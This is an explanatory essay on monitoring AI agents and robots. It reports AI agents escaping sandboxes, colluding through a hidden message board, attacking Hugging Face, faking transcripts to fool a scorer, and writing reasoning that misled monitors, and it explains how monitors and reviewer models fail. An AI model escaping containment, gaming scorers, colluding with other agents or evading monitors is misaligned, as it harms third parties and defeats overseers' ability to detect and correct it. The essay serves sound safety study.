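The model's mistaken account can also mislead the monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions, their results and the user's messages, the monitor flagged about 50%.

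## Can a person, or another machine, keep up in real time?

Anthropic's monitor worked from a finished record of the Mythos 5 incident, with no deadline. When a monitor watches a running machine, sensing, readout, judgement and intervention each take time, and all of them have to finish before the harm happens.

### A delay budget for one robot

Suppose the delivery robot on the control-room screen is rolling towards the kerb at 1.5 metres per second, and the kerb is 2 metres away. If its brakes slow it by 3 metres per second every second, it needs 0.375 metres to stop. The brakes therefore have to come on within (2 − 0.375) / 1.5 = 1.08 seconds. Plausible delays, in seconds, might be:

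| Step | Remote operator | Program on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Camera captures the scene and software processes it | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Picture reaches the control room and appears on the screen | 0.25 | 0 |
| Operator or program recognises the danger and decides to stop | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Command reaches the brakes | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.45 | 0.13 |

In 1.45 seconds the robot travels about 2.2 metres, so it is in the road before the operator's command arrives. The program, by contrast, stops it about 1.4 metres short of the kerb. Even with no transmission delays, the operator's command would still arrive too late, because it would take 1.10 seconds.

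Showing the operator the robot's predictions could help. If the screen shows the robot's predicted position five seconds ahead, the operator can see that it will cross the kerb while it is still 7.5 metres away. But a program on the robot can use the same prediction to brake sooner. The operator helps mainly when the robot's model is wrong, for example when its map is missing a kerb that the operator can see on a street camera.

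There is also too much to look at. If a consequence engine evaluates 30 actions twice a second and simulates ten seconds of each, it produces 600 seconds of simulated future every second. A person watching at normal speed would need ten minutes to see what the robot simulated in one second.

### What watching does to people

The budget optimistically assumes that the operator is looking at the right screen when the trouble starts. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and report the rare double steps. They missed about 15% of these in the first half-hour and more than 25% in later half-hours.

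Reliable automation can make people worse at catching its mistakes. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave people a flight task in which they steered and managed fuel while a program monitored the engine gauges, and they were supposed to step in when the program missed a fault. They caught about 80% of the missed faults when the program's reliability kept changing, but only about a third when it was constant. They did much better when watching the gauges was their only job. An operator supervising ten well-behaved robots has both disadvantages, because the robots are consistently reliable and the operator has to divide attention among them.

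The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg had a safety operator at the wheel, whose job was to take over if the software failed. The operator was looking at a phone until about a second before impact. The National Transportation Safety Board linked the distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works.

A live view of a machine's internal model also competes for attention. *A Breakdown in Simultaneous Information Processing* (Richard Haines, 1991) describes pilots landing in a simulator with a head-up display, which projects flight data onto the view ahead. On some landings another aeroplane stood on the runway, and two pilots using the display never noticed it.

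Seeing how a system works doesn't reliably help people catch its errors either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a statistical model's help. Those who could see the model's workings were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. These experiments didn't involve robots, but they are a reason to be cautious about the gains Wortham and colleagues found when they displayed a robot's plan.

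### Why machines do the first watching

A language-model agent often gives its overseers more time than a robot does, but far more to read. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) argued that manual monitoring of agents would almost certainly not scale, because nobody can practically review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a superior programmer. By 2026, a single agent's record could run to millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens.

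Reading only short extracts is risky, because steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to something harmful. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during internal use in ways its pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access, added monitoring of whole trajectories (everything an agent does from start to finish), and then restored access to a limited group.

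Software now does most of the first reading, and people review what it flags. This helps only where the software is running, and in July 2026 OpenAI was not running its misconduct monitors on the tests where they turned out to be needed most.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It gave tens of thousands of agents exercises from ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a target program through a specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had disabled some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents later involved used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and most or all of the others used GPT-5.6 Sol.

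METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces much of the trouble to impossible exercises. ExploitGym's creators estimate that nobody can break into 30–40% of the targets in the intended way. Agents with such a target looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that a shared service for downloading software also let them leave each other notes. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their exercises, but METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

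OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence of events:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the shared service | An internal team noticed some of this at around the same time |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network, which set off a security alert | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
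| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service until it went down | Staff found that agents had administrator access, took the service offline and revoked their credentials |
| 8–9 July | Set up a new message board after testing resumed, and got online again | None |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and ran code on its production systems | None |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems, which set off another alert | Staff investigated, connected the agents to Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

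Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection nine days after the first break-in.

Faster sensors would not have solved this. The alert came on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Investigators correctly worked out that agents were using the service as a message board, but didn't think this was a reason to stop. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not appreciate the message board's significance in early July.

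Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in these evaluations. The early alerts came from general security tools, which could show that something was scanning the network but not the reasons the agents had written down. A monitor that read their reasoning might have made the danger more obvious, but the people on call would still have had to act.

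### Four layers, then a person

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) lists four layers of machine monitoring, followed by a human response. The early layers use little computation, and the later ones use more.

Activation probes run first because they add little computation to what the model is already doing. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*, OpenAI sets them to catch as many possible problems as they can, accepting some false alarms. It also sends a random 5% of the traffic the probes clear to the next layer. Diario TI reports that OpenAI does this because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct.

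Traffic from reinforcement learning on OpenAI's most advanced models and from employees' use of its coding agent, Codex, skips the probes and goes straight to the second layer. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. All of this traffic therefore gets closer review, whether or not a probe would have reacted to it.

The second layer is a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. For traffic that skips the probes, the model reads these at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

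If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent takes over. It can read the monitored agent's full history, look up what a test was for, and run code in isolation to examine the evidence. One type of investigator looks for security incidents that may need intervention, and another looks for behaviour that researchers may want to study.

For sensitive work, a fourth layer compares the agent's record with network logs and other evidence from outside the conversation. An agent's own record can be false, so the logs provide a separate check, as a second rangefinder does on a robot. In July, the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and worked out how to make it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. METR found such fakes in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The fakes were all small, obvious tests of the technique.

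High-priority security alerts typically reach OpenAI's staff within 15 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Some critical alerts can pause the activity automatically.

A delay budget for an agent might therefore allow 30 minutes until the next check, 15 for the alert to reach someone and 30 for a decision. That makes 75 minutes, plus whatever time the reviewer needs. This delay is acceptable only if the agent can't do serious damage in the meantime, so the system depends on containment to slow the agent down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) recommends training the most advanced models with no live internet access, and describes teams of OpenAI's strongest models that continually try to break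 out of the containment.

OpenAI could shorten the delay by making every agent wait for approval, but it runs the monitors alongside training so that training can continue during investigations. It also leaves the model's reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training example, because changing it might teach the model to conceal misconduct, as OpenAI has seen agents do.

Monitoring works differently for customers, because OpenAI's reviewers do not routinely look at cases flagged in outside use. Where the product supports it, the system pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. The person reviewing a flagged case may then be a user who was relying on the agent to work without being watched.

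### A replay and a live alarm

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying what the agents had done in July. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That would have left plenty of time on a 75-minute budget.

The result is encouraging because the misconduct was real rather than staged for the test. But OpenAI expanded the system in response to this incident, so the monitor's designers already knew about the problem. Diario TI notes that the company did the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation.

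The agents in a recording also can't react to the monitor. GPT-6 Astra wrote less reasoning when told about a monitor, and agents that were researching how to falsify their transcripts might have done more. A recording doesn't include the people who get the alert, either. OpenAI believes its responders would have had time to stop the agents. That is probably true, but responders also had time on 27 June.

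A live case in September is better evidence on these points. During training, a model used a configuration error to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, while the training run was still going. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment. The whole process, from the first flag to the pause, worked on an incident that happened after OpenAI built the system.

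It is still one success, and the model was already online when the alarm went off. To estimate how often the system works, an auditor would also need to know about the cases it missed, and those don't produce alerts. The auditor could stage attacks without telling the responders and count how many they stop in time.

### False alarms and cost

The layers exist partly to protect people from false alarms. Suppose agents complete 100,000 sessions, ten of which contain serious misconduct. The probes catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless sessions. The reviewer wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions it gets, and the investigator 5%. Each of them also misses one real case:

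| Stage | Sessions with misconduct | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 10 | 99,990 |
| Goes to the reviewer, including the random 5% | 9 | About 14,500 |
| Goes to the investigator | 8 | About 145 |
| Goes to a person | 7 | About 7 |

The person gets 14 alerts, and half of them are real. Without the investigator, the person would get about 153 alerts, only 8 of them real, and would soon expect false alarms. The probes save money because the reviewer reads only about a seventh of the traffic. But each layer that reduces the work also misses a real case.

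A session that the probes wrongly clear has only a 5% chance of being in the random sample, so the sample is unlikely to catch any single case. It is much better at finding a problem that recurs. If the same kind of misconduct gets past the probes in 60 sessions, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, though the reviewer still has to recognise the misconduct.

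These rates are invented, and an auditor would need real ones. They may be hard to get, since AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. Detailed investigation is also expensive. METR estimates that in six days of examining the July incident it used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free.

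### Reviewers that take the agent's side

Most of those credits paid for GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts, because METR's researchers could not have read them all. They found that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent with stolen credentials had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent-looking description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers had a second copy of Sol check, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

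Anthropic's monitor made a similar mistake with Mythos 5 when it accepted the agent's claim that its surroundings were a simulation. A human reviewer can be fooled too, but METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors. Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that Sol lied in its reviews, but is not confident that it would have noticed any lies.

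*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. A company's own model is available and may be the only one capable enough to follow the agent's work. But a monitor that learned the same habits as the agent may accept the same excuses, and adding more copies of it will help less than adding the same number of independent reviewers.

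### Who outside the company can look?

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the incident independently. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, along with the contents of the main message board, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They had far more to examine than the public, or the city inspector with the delivery robots, would normally see.

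Their access still had important gaps. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack, so they couldn't replay a decision with one fact changed, as Anthropic did with its incidents. OpenAI had cut off its own researchers' access to that model too. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but not retrieve it themselves. During the first visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later visit gave them a much broader set, and they substantially revised their report.

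The terms also limited what they could ask. OpenAI restricted the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The terms also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. An outsider could therefore confirm much of what the agents did, but not whether the monitoring had been adequate or the proposed repairs would work.

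OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where marked. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their judgement calls during drafting. They stand by their conclusions.

Late in 2026, companies began to give outsiders longer-term access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company within agreed limits. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact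 confidential information and ask for delays. Goodfire's independence is open to question, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it.

monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that embedded evaluators should test specific claims about a company's monitors. One is that the monitors cover every setting in which the company uses its models internally. Others are that they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. An evaluator who had checked coverage at OpenAI in June would have found the gap that mattered in July. That check requires a list of where the models run and where the monitors run, and no ability to interpret activations.

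### What European law requires

All of this access is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties, but mainly on systems classed as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how they work. It does not generally require a record of the alternatives a system considered and rejected, which Winfield's ethical black box could store.

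Article 14 requires designers to make effective human oversight possible while a high-risk system is in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Awareness alone probably won't keep someone alert through a long shift. The article sets no maximum response time, so a designer has to work out whether a person could press the stop button soon enough.

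The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to delay the duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules.

Even then, the two articles would probably not cover a repeat of the Hugging Face incident. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, and the agents in July were taking an internal test and ran mostly on a model that OpenAI did not plan to sell. The makers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, including reporting serious incidents. Those duties might apply, but they do not give an outside inspector a live view of the agents.

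## Which limits would remain with perfect instruments?

Even if the city inspector had a copy of the delivery robot's program and could see every number inside it, without delay or redaction, some questions would still have no reliable answer. A few of these limits are mathematical and apply to every monitor. Others come from how people build and train the robot, and a different design could remove them.

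### The diamond in the vault

The inspector would still need to translate the numbers into something she understands. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) studied this step in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its world model takes in the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out actions whose video looks good to them. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, and the predicted video would still look perfect.

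The world model can predict that video for the right reason only if it represents the swap somewhere in its numbers. Researchers could therefore train a reporter, an extra piece of network that reads those numbers and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" But they can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. One, called a direct translator, finds the world model's estimate of where the diamond is and puts it into words. The other, called a human simulator, predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

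| Case | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Training: a clumsy thief takes it | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| Later: a skilled thief leaves a fake | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

Only the last case separates the two reporters, and people can't label it correctly because the video is misleading. If the training labels contain mistakes, the human simulator has an advantage, since it reproduces them. Better instruments don't help, because both reporters already have access to every number in the world model.

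### Attempts to get the honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues test each proposed solution by looking for a case that defeats it. One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 will miss the trick, so a reporter that copies this observer will lose marks. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all 100, will get full marks and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

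Another proposal is to favour simple reporters. A human simulator needs a model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the AI's concepts and human ones. But if the AI's model is very large and unlike a person's, the dictionary could be more complicated than the model of how people reason. For example, the AI might track atoms and have no single variable for "diamond". Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch.

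They were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so their counterexamples don't show that these methods would fail on ordinary systems. But Friedl, Ward and colleagues have since proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) that part of the difficulty is general. If the people or programs judging an AI's answers make mistakes that it can learn to predict, an AI that does as well as possible in training will reproduce those mistakes. If the judges make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest AI or one that simulates its judges.

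The theorem doesn't give the odds of each outcome. It also covers only training methods that don't favor one equally capable AI over another, so it might not apply to a method that examines how the AI computes its answers. In one respect the real problem is harder than the theorem's version, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables.

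ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a method that does examine the computation. Researchers would collect cases in which the diamond really stayed put, and work out why the world model predicts a diamond on camera. The normal explanation is that light keeps reflecting off the same stable object. In a new case, they would check whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction. If a thief has left a fake, the picture stays the same because someone copied the diamond's appearance. The normal explanation then fails, which raises an alarm even if nobody understands the theft.

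This requires explanations of large neural networks that nobody can yet produce. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) took a small step towards them using untrained networks with random weights. They calculated a network's average output from its weights, without running any examples through it. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this was in some cases over 100 times as efficient as running examples, and its advantage grew for rarer events.

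Paul Christiano, who returned to run ARC in 2026, gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes two bets. He thinks the first, that all computational phenomena have good explanations, is very likely true. He gives the second, that finding these explanations for neural networks is practical, less than a 50% chance. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* also objects that a search for explanations of a model's good performance might never explain its scheming if the scheming doesn't affect performance. ARC replied in 2026 that it now has much clearer answers to most such questions.

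Other researchers are trying methods they can test sooner. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under evaluators of varying quality, in the hope that it will behave as an ideal evaluator would want. The model has to extrapolate beyond any evaluator people can supply, and Friedl and colleagues' theorem is a reason to doubt that anyone can guarantee it will do so correctly.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models that researchers trained to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The best way to extract the secret was to write the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue. Methods that read activations helped less. The researchers could check the results because they had planted the secrets, but nobody can check this way when the secret is a fact that only the AI has worked out.

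The autoencoders that describe activations in English do not solve the problem either. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested one by giving its reconstructor the real activation and two competing descriptions. When the wrong description came from a different conversation, the reconstructor matched the activation to the right one in all 320 comparisons. When the wrong description differed by a single false claim, it did so only 60.2% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The standard error (the typical error from using a small sample) was 6.7 percentage points, so the gap could be chance. These false claims were also about the text of the conversation, not the model's reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the training only requires a description to identify an activation, not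 to explain it.

### What a finite record can settle

Suppose the translation is perfect too. The inspector can then see everything the robot has done so far, but a rule may also concern what it will do later. Runtime verification is the branch of computer science that checks running systems against stated rules. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes a version in which a monitor gives one of three verdicts after each step: the system has definitely kept the rule, it has definitely broken the rule, or the record is inconclusive.

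If a robot must never enter the playground, a single entry proves that it has broken the rule. But a thousand days without an entry don't prove that it will keep the rule, because it could enter on day 1,001. The record can confirm that the robot never enters only if something rules out a later entry, for example if the firm scraps the robot.

The rule "the robot will eventually hand back control" works the other way round, because a record can confirm it but can't refute it. Suppose the robot takes over from its operator at 10:00. If it hands back control at 10:40, that confirms the rule. If it still has control at 10:40, it hasn't broken the rule, since it could hand back control later, and the same is true however long the operator waits.

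Adding a deadline makes the rule much more useful. If the robot has to hand back control within ten minutes, an auditor can tell from the record after ten minutes at most whether it complied. But with a fixed deadline, a sensible delay may count as a failure, for instance if the robot is halfway across a road and handing back control would be dangerous.

| Rule | Can a finite record refute it? | Can a finite record confirm it? |
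|---|---|---|
| Never enters the playground | Yes | No |
| Eventually hands back control once | No | Yes |
| Always hands back control again, however long it runs | No | No |
| Hands back control within ten minutes of 10:00 | Yes | Yes |
| Hands back control within ten minutes every time | Yes | No |

*Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) classifies rules like the first as safety properties and rules like the second as co-safety properties. The third resembles "occurs infinitely often", an example in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) that is neither a safety nor a co-safety property.

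In this field, "monitorable" has a narrower meaning than it does for AI companies. A monitor for an unmonitorable rule can reach a state from which no verdict is possible (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022, *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*). The first two rules are monitorable because a verdict always remains possible until one arrives, although a monitor may wait forever for it. The third is unmonitorable because no verdict is possible even at the start.

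Even when a rule is monitorable, the monitor may reach its verdict too late to prevent a violation. It can prove that the robot has broken the playground rule only once the robot is in the playground. To keep the robot out, engineers need a rule that it would break earlier, such as one against driving towards the playground when it is closer than its stopping distance.

Some faults also leave no trace in the record. Suppose a hairline crack in the robot's axle changes none of its sensor readings. A cracked robot and a sound one produce identical records, and no monitor that relies on those records can tell them apart, even if it can read every number in the robot's computer. If the crack always makes the axle wobble eventually, a monitor will detect it at some point. But if there is no limit on how long the wobble takes to appear, as in one of Bollig's examples, nobody can promise to detect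 the crack by a particular time. A strain sensor on the axle could remove both problems.

### Rice's theorem and what it leaves open

The inspector might try to avoid the wait by analysing the robot's program. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a general limit on such analysis. Rice's theorem covers any property of what programs compute, as opposed to how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no single procedure can correctly determine whether each possible program has it.

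The same reasoning applies to the playground. If someone had a procedure that could determine, for every robot program, whether the robot would ever drive in, they could use it to check whether any other program, P, ever finishes. They would write a robot program that makes the robot stand still while it runs P and drive into the playground if P finishes, then apply the procedure to that program. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine whether every program finishes, so the playground procedure can't exist. Better instruments wouldn't help, because the procedure in this argument already has the robot's entire program.

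The theorem rules out much less than it may seem to. An inspector who wants to know whether the robot entered the playground between nine and five can look at the log. Engineers can also put a small gate between the planner and the motors to block any command that would take the robot across the boundary. They then have to verify the gate, the position estimate and the brakes, but don't have to predict everything the planner might do.

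A checker may also answer "don't know". If the city licenses only programs that the checker can prove safe, it will reject some harmless ones, but it won't need a procedure that works for every program.

Designers can make the system easier to check. Bollig proves that a procedure can always determine whether a finite-state system satisfies a rule written in a certain formal language. This kind of check is called model checking, and Dennis, Fisher and Winfield used it on their model of an ethical consequence engine. Rice's theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite. But this helps little in practice with a large neural network, because even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Model checkers can often avoid examining states one by one,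 but this works best when the design is small or regular.

### Why a self-model leaves things out

A self-model that takes up only part of a machine generally can't contain everything about that machine, so an inspector who saves effort by reading only the robot's self-model may miss something.

A machine with 1,000 bits of memory might use 200 of them to hold its self-model. The self-model can then have 2²⁰⁰ versions and the other 800 bits can be in 2⁸⁰⁰ states, so each version corresponds, on average, to 2⁶⁰⁰ states of the rest of the machine. A bit-for-bit copy of the whole machine would take up all 1,000 bits and leave none for anything else. Compression helps only to the extent that the memory contains redundant information.

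A machine can store its complete design. Programmers have long written programs that print their own full source code. The machine's current state is harder to store completely because it changes as the machine runs, including when the machine updates its self-model.

It is even harder for a robot to predict its own future in full. The consequence engine simulates the robot's ordinary controller. If it also simulated itself in full, the simulated engine would have to run its own simulations, which would contain further engines, and so on. The designer therefore has to stop at some level and leave the rest out.

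An auditor who reads only the self-model may miss faults in whatever it leaves out. Suppose the robot's self-model covers its battery, brakes and wheels, but not the routine that updates it. If that routine freezes, the self-model will still show healthy brakes after they have worn out. Someone who reads the rest of the memory could see that the updates have stopped.

An outside computer with enough memory doesn't have the same storage problem, because it can hold a copy of all 1,000 of the robot's bits and still have room to analyse them. The auditor should therefore ask for the self-model, the surrounding state, and a list of what the self-model omits.

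### Yampolskiy's case against monitoring

In *On monitorability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2024) argues more broadly that neither people nor other AIs can monitor advanced AI well enough to reliably foresee some of its capabilities, including dangerous ones. He defines monitorability as the ability to accurately predict a system's potential advanced capabilities, for any input, before they appear.

One of Yampolskiy's reasons is that a capability can stay hidden until someone happens to provide the input that brings it out. Other researchers have questioned whether new capabilities appear suddenly, because smaller models often have earlier versions of them. Yampolskiy replies that this doesn't help with capabilities nobody tests for. He also warns that an AI could cooperate until it became powerful enough to resist control, so a good record would not prove it was safe.

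He also relies on computational irreducibility, Stephen Wolfram's idea that the only way to find out what some complex systems will do is to run them step by step. He cites a result by Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann that an observer cannot always tell from a robot's program whether it will always obey given rules. Like Rice's theorem, this result rules out a check that works for every program, but it does not rule out gates or checkable designs.

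Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets a slight change to any input change the model's answer. In some constructions, no efficient test can distinguish the model from a clean one, even with full access to its code, so an auditor with perfect instruments could see every number in the model before it is used and still miss the backdoor. ARC expects an attack to be far easier to recognise when someone supplies the altered input, which is a reason to keep monitoring after the audit.

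The best reply to Yampolskiy's general conclusion is that useful monitoring often requires much less than his definition does. For example, a gate can keep a robot out of a playground without anyone foreseeing every skill the robot might acquire. This reply is weaker when the first use of a capability could do irreversible harm and nothing would block it, as might happen if an AI found a new way to escape its containment.

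Yampolskiy's appeal to irreducibility is also weaker than a proof, because he doesn't show that the dangerous capabilities of neural networks are irreducible. Even a system that nobody can predict exactly may be predictable in the respects that matter. Engineers can predict the pressure in a tank of gas, for example, though nobody can follow every molecule. Christiano points out that people have eventually explained nearly every surprising regularity in simpler computations. For now, though, the evidence from large models favours Yampolskiy. According to *Returning to ARC*, researchers have to run GPT-5.6 and count its successes to find out how often it solves simple, randomly generated maths problems, because nobody can predict this by analysing its workings.

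Yampolskiy also writes that emergent properties can't be detected in advance "by definition". If that is true by definition, the claim covers whatever turns out to surprise people, but developers can't use it to work out which dangers are unpredictable. He accepts that some specific capabilities may be predictable, so developers can still test for the dangers they have thought of, but they can't guarantee that their list is complete. This is a practical problem. OpenAI's model for long-running tasks failed during internal use in ways that its tests had missed.

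### Which limits can a designer remove?

Some of these limits apply to every monitor, however good its access. Others depend on the sensors, the training method or the kind of system that people choose to build:

| Limit | Where it applies | What can be done |
|---|---|---|
| A finite record can't settle some rules about an unlimited future | Every monitor | Set a deadline or an end date |
| No procedure can decide what every program will do | Every checker that must accept any program and always answer | Restrict the programs or allow "don't know" |
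| A fault leaves the record unchanged | Every monitor that uses that record | Add a sensor that the fault affects |
| A self-model omits part of the machine | Anyone who reads only the self-model | Read the rest of the machine too |
| A reporter may give the answer a person would believe | Reporters trained only on judgements of their answers | Find a training method that also examines how they reach those answers |

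The measures for the first two limits change the question being asked, while those for the other limits change the evidence or the AI itself. The decline in monitorability that the AI Security Institute measured is a limit that depends on design, because a model that had to write down more of its reasoning would be easier to monitor. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) applies a similar idea to activations by training the monitored model so that people can check explanations of its internal state.

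Ontology mismatch might remain even with perfect instruments, because nobody has shown whether every capable AI's model of the world can be translated into human concepts. It's also unclear whether there would be one correct translation, since an agent's behaviour can fit more than one world model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as an open question whether researchers should expect a single correct account of how a network works. Designers could avoid some of the problem by building machines around variables that people already understand, as Winfield did with the consequence engine, but nobody knows how much ability a general-purpose AI would lose as a result.

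## What does a normal reading prove about the machine?

Suppose the control-room screen shows the delivery robot on the pavement, with the kerb two metres to its right and nothing unusual. The city inspector could conclude that the software represents the kerb, that it does not represent any danger nearby, that it is using the kerb's position to steer the robot, or that the robot will stay on the pavement tomorrow. The picture supports some of these conclusions much more strongly than others.

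### Four claims

In this table, X can be anything a machine might represent, such as a kerb, a plan to cheat or a suspicion that it is being tested:

| Claim | Readout fidelity | Causal use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine now represents X | The reading rarely appears without X | Not needed | Not needed |
| The machine does not represent X | The reading nearly always appears with X, whatever form X takes | Not needed | Not needed |
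| X drives its action | Needed to identify X | Changing X changes the action as predicted | Not needed |
| It will behave properly | Needed for every state the argument relies on | Needed, including in new situations | Needed for both the world and the machine itself |

The first two claims need different kinds of fidelity. When a model had just said it suspected it was being tested, Anthropic's autoencoder descriptions often left the suspicion out, so a description that mentions it is much better evidence than one that doesn't. The second claim is reassuring when an agent does not represent a plan to cheat, but alarming when a robot does not represent the pedestrian in front of it.

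All three properties together do not establish the fourth claim. Vanderelst and Winfield's aggressive robot could have had an accurate simulation that drove its choices and appeared correctly on a screen, and still have pointed people to the wrong button. The auditor also has to know the machine's goal.

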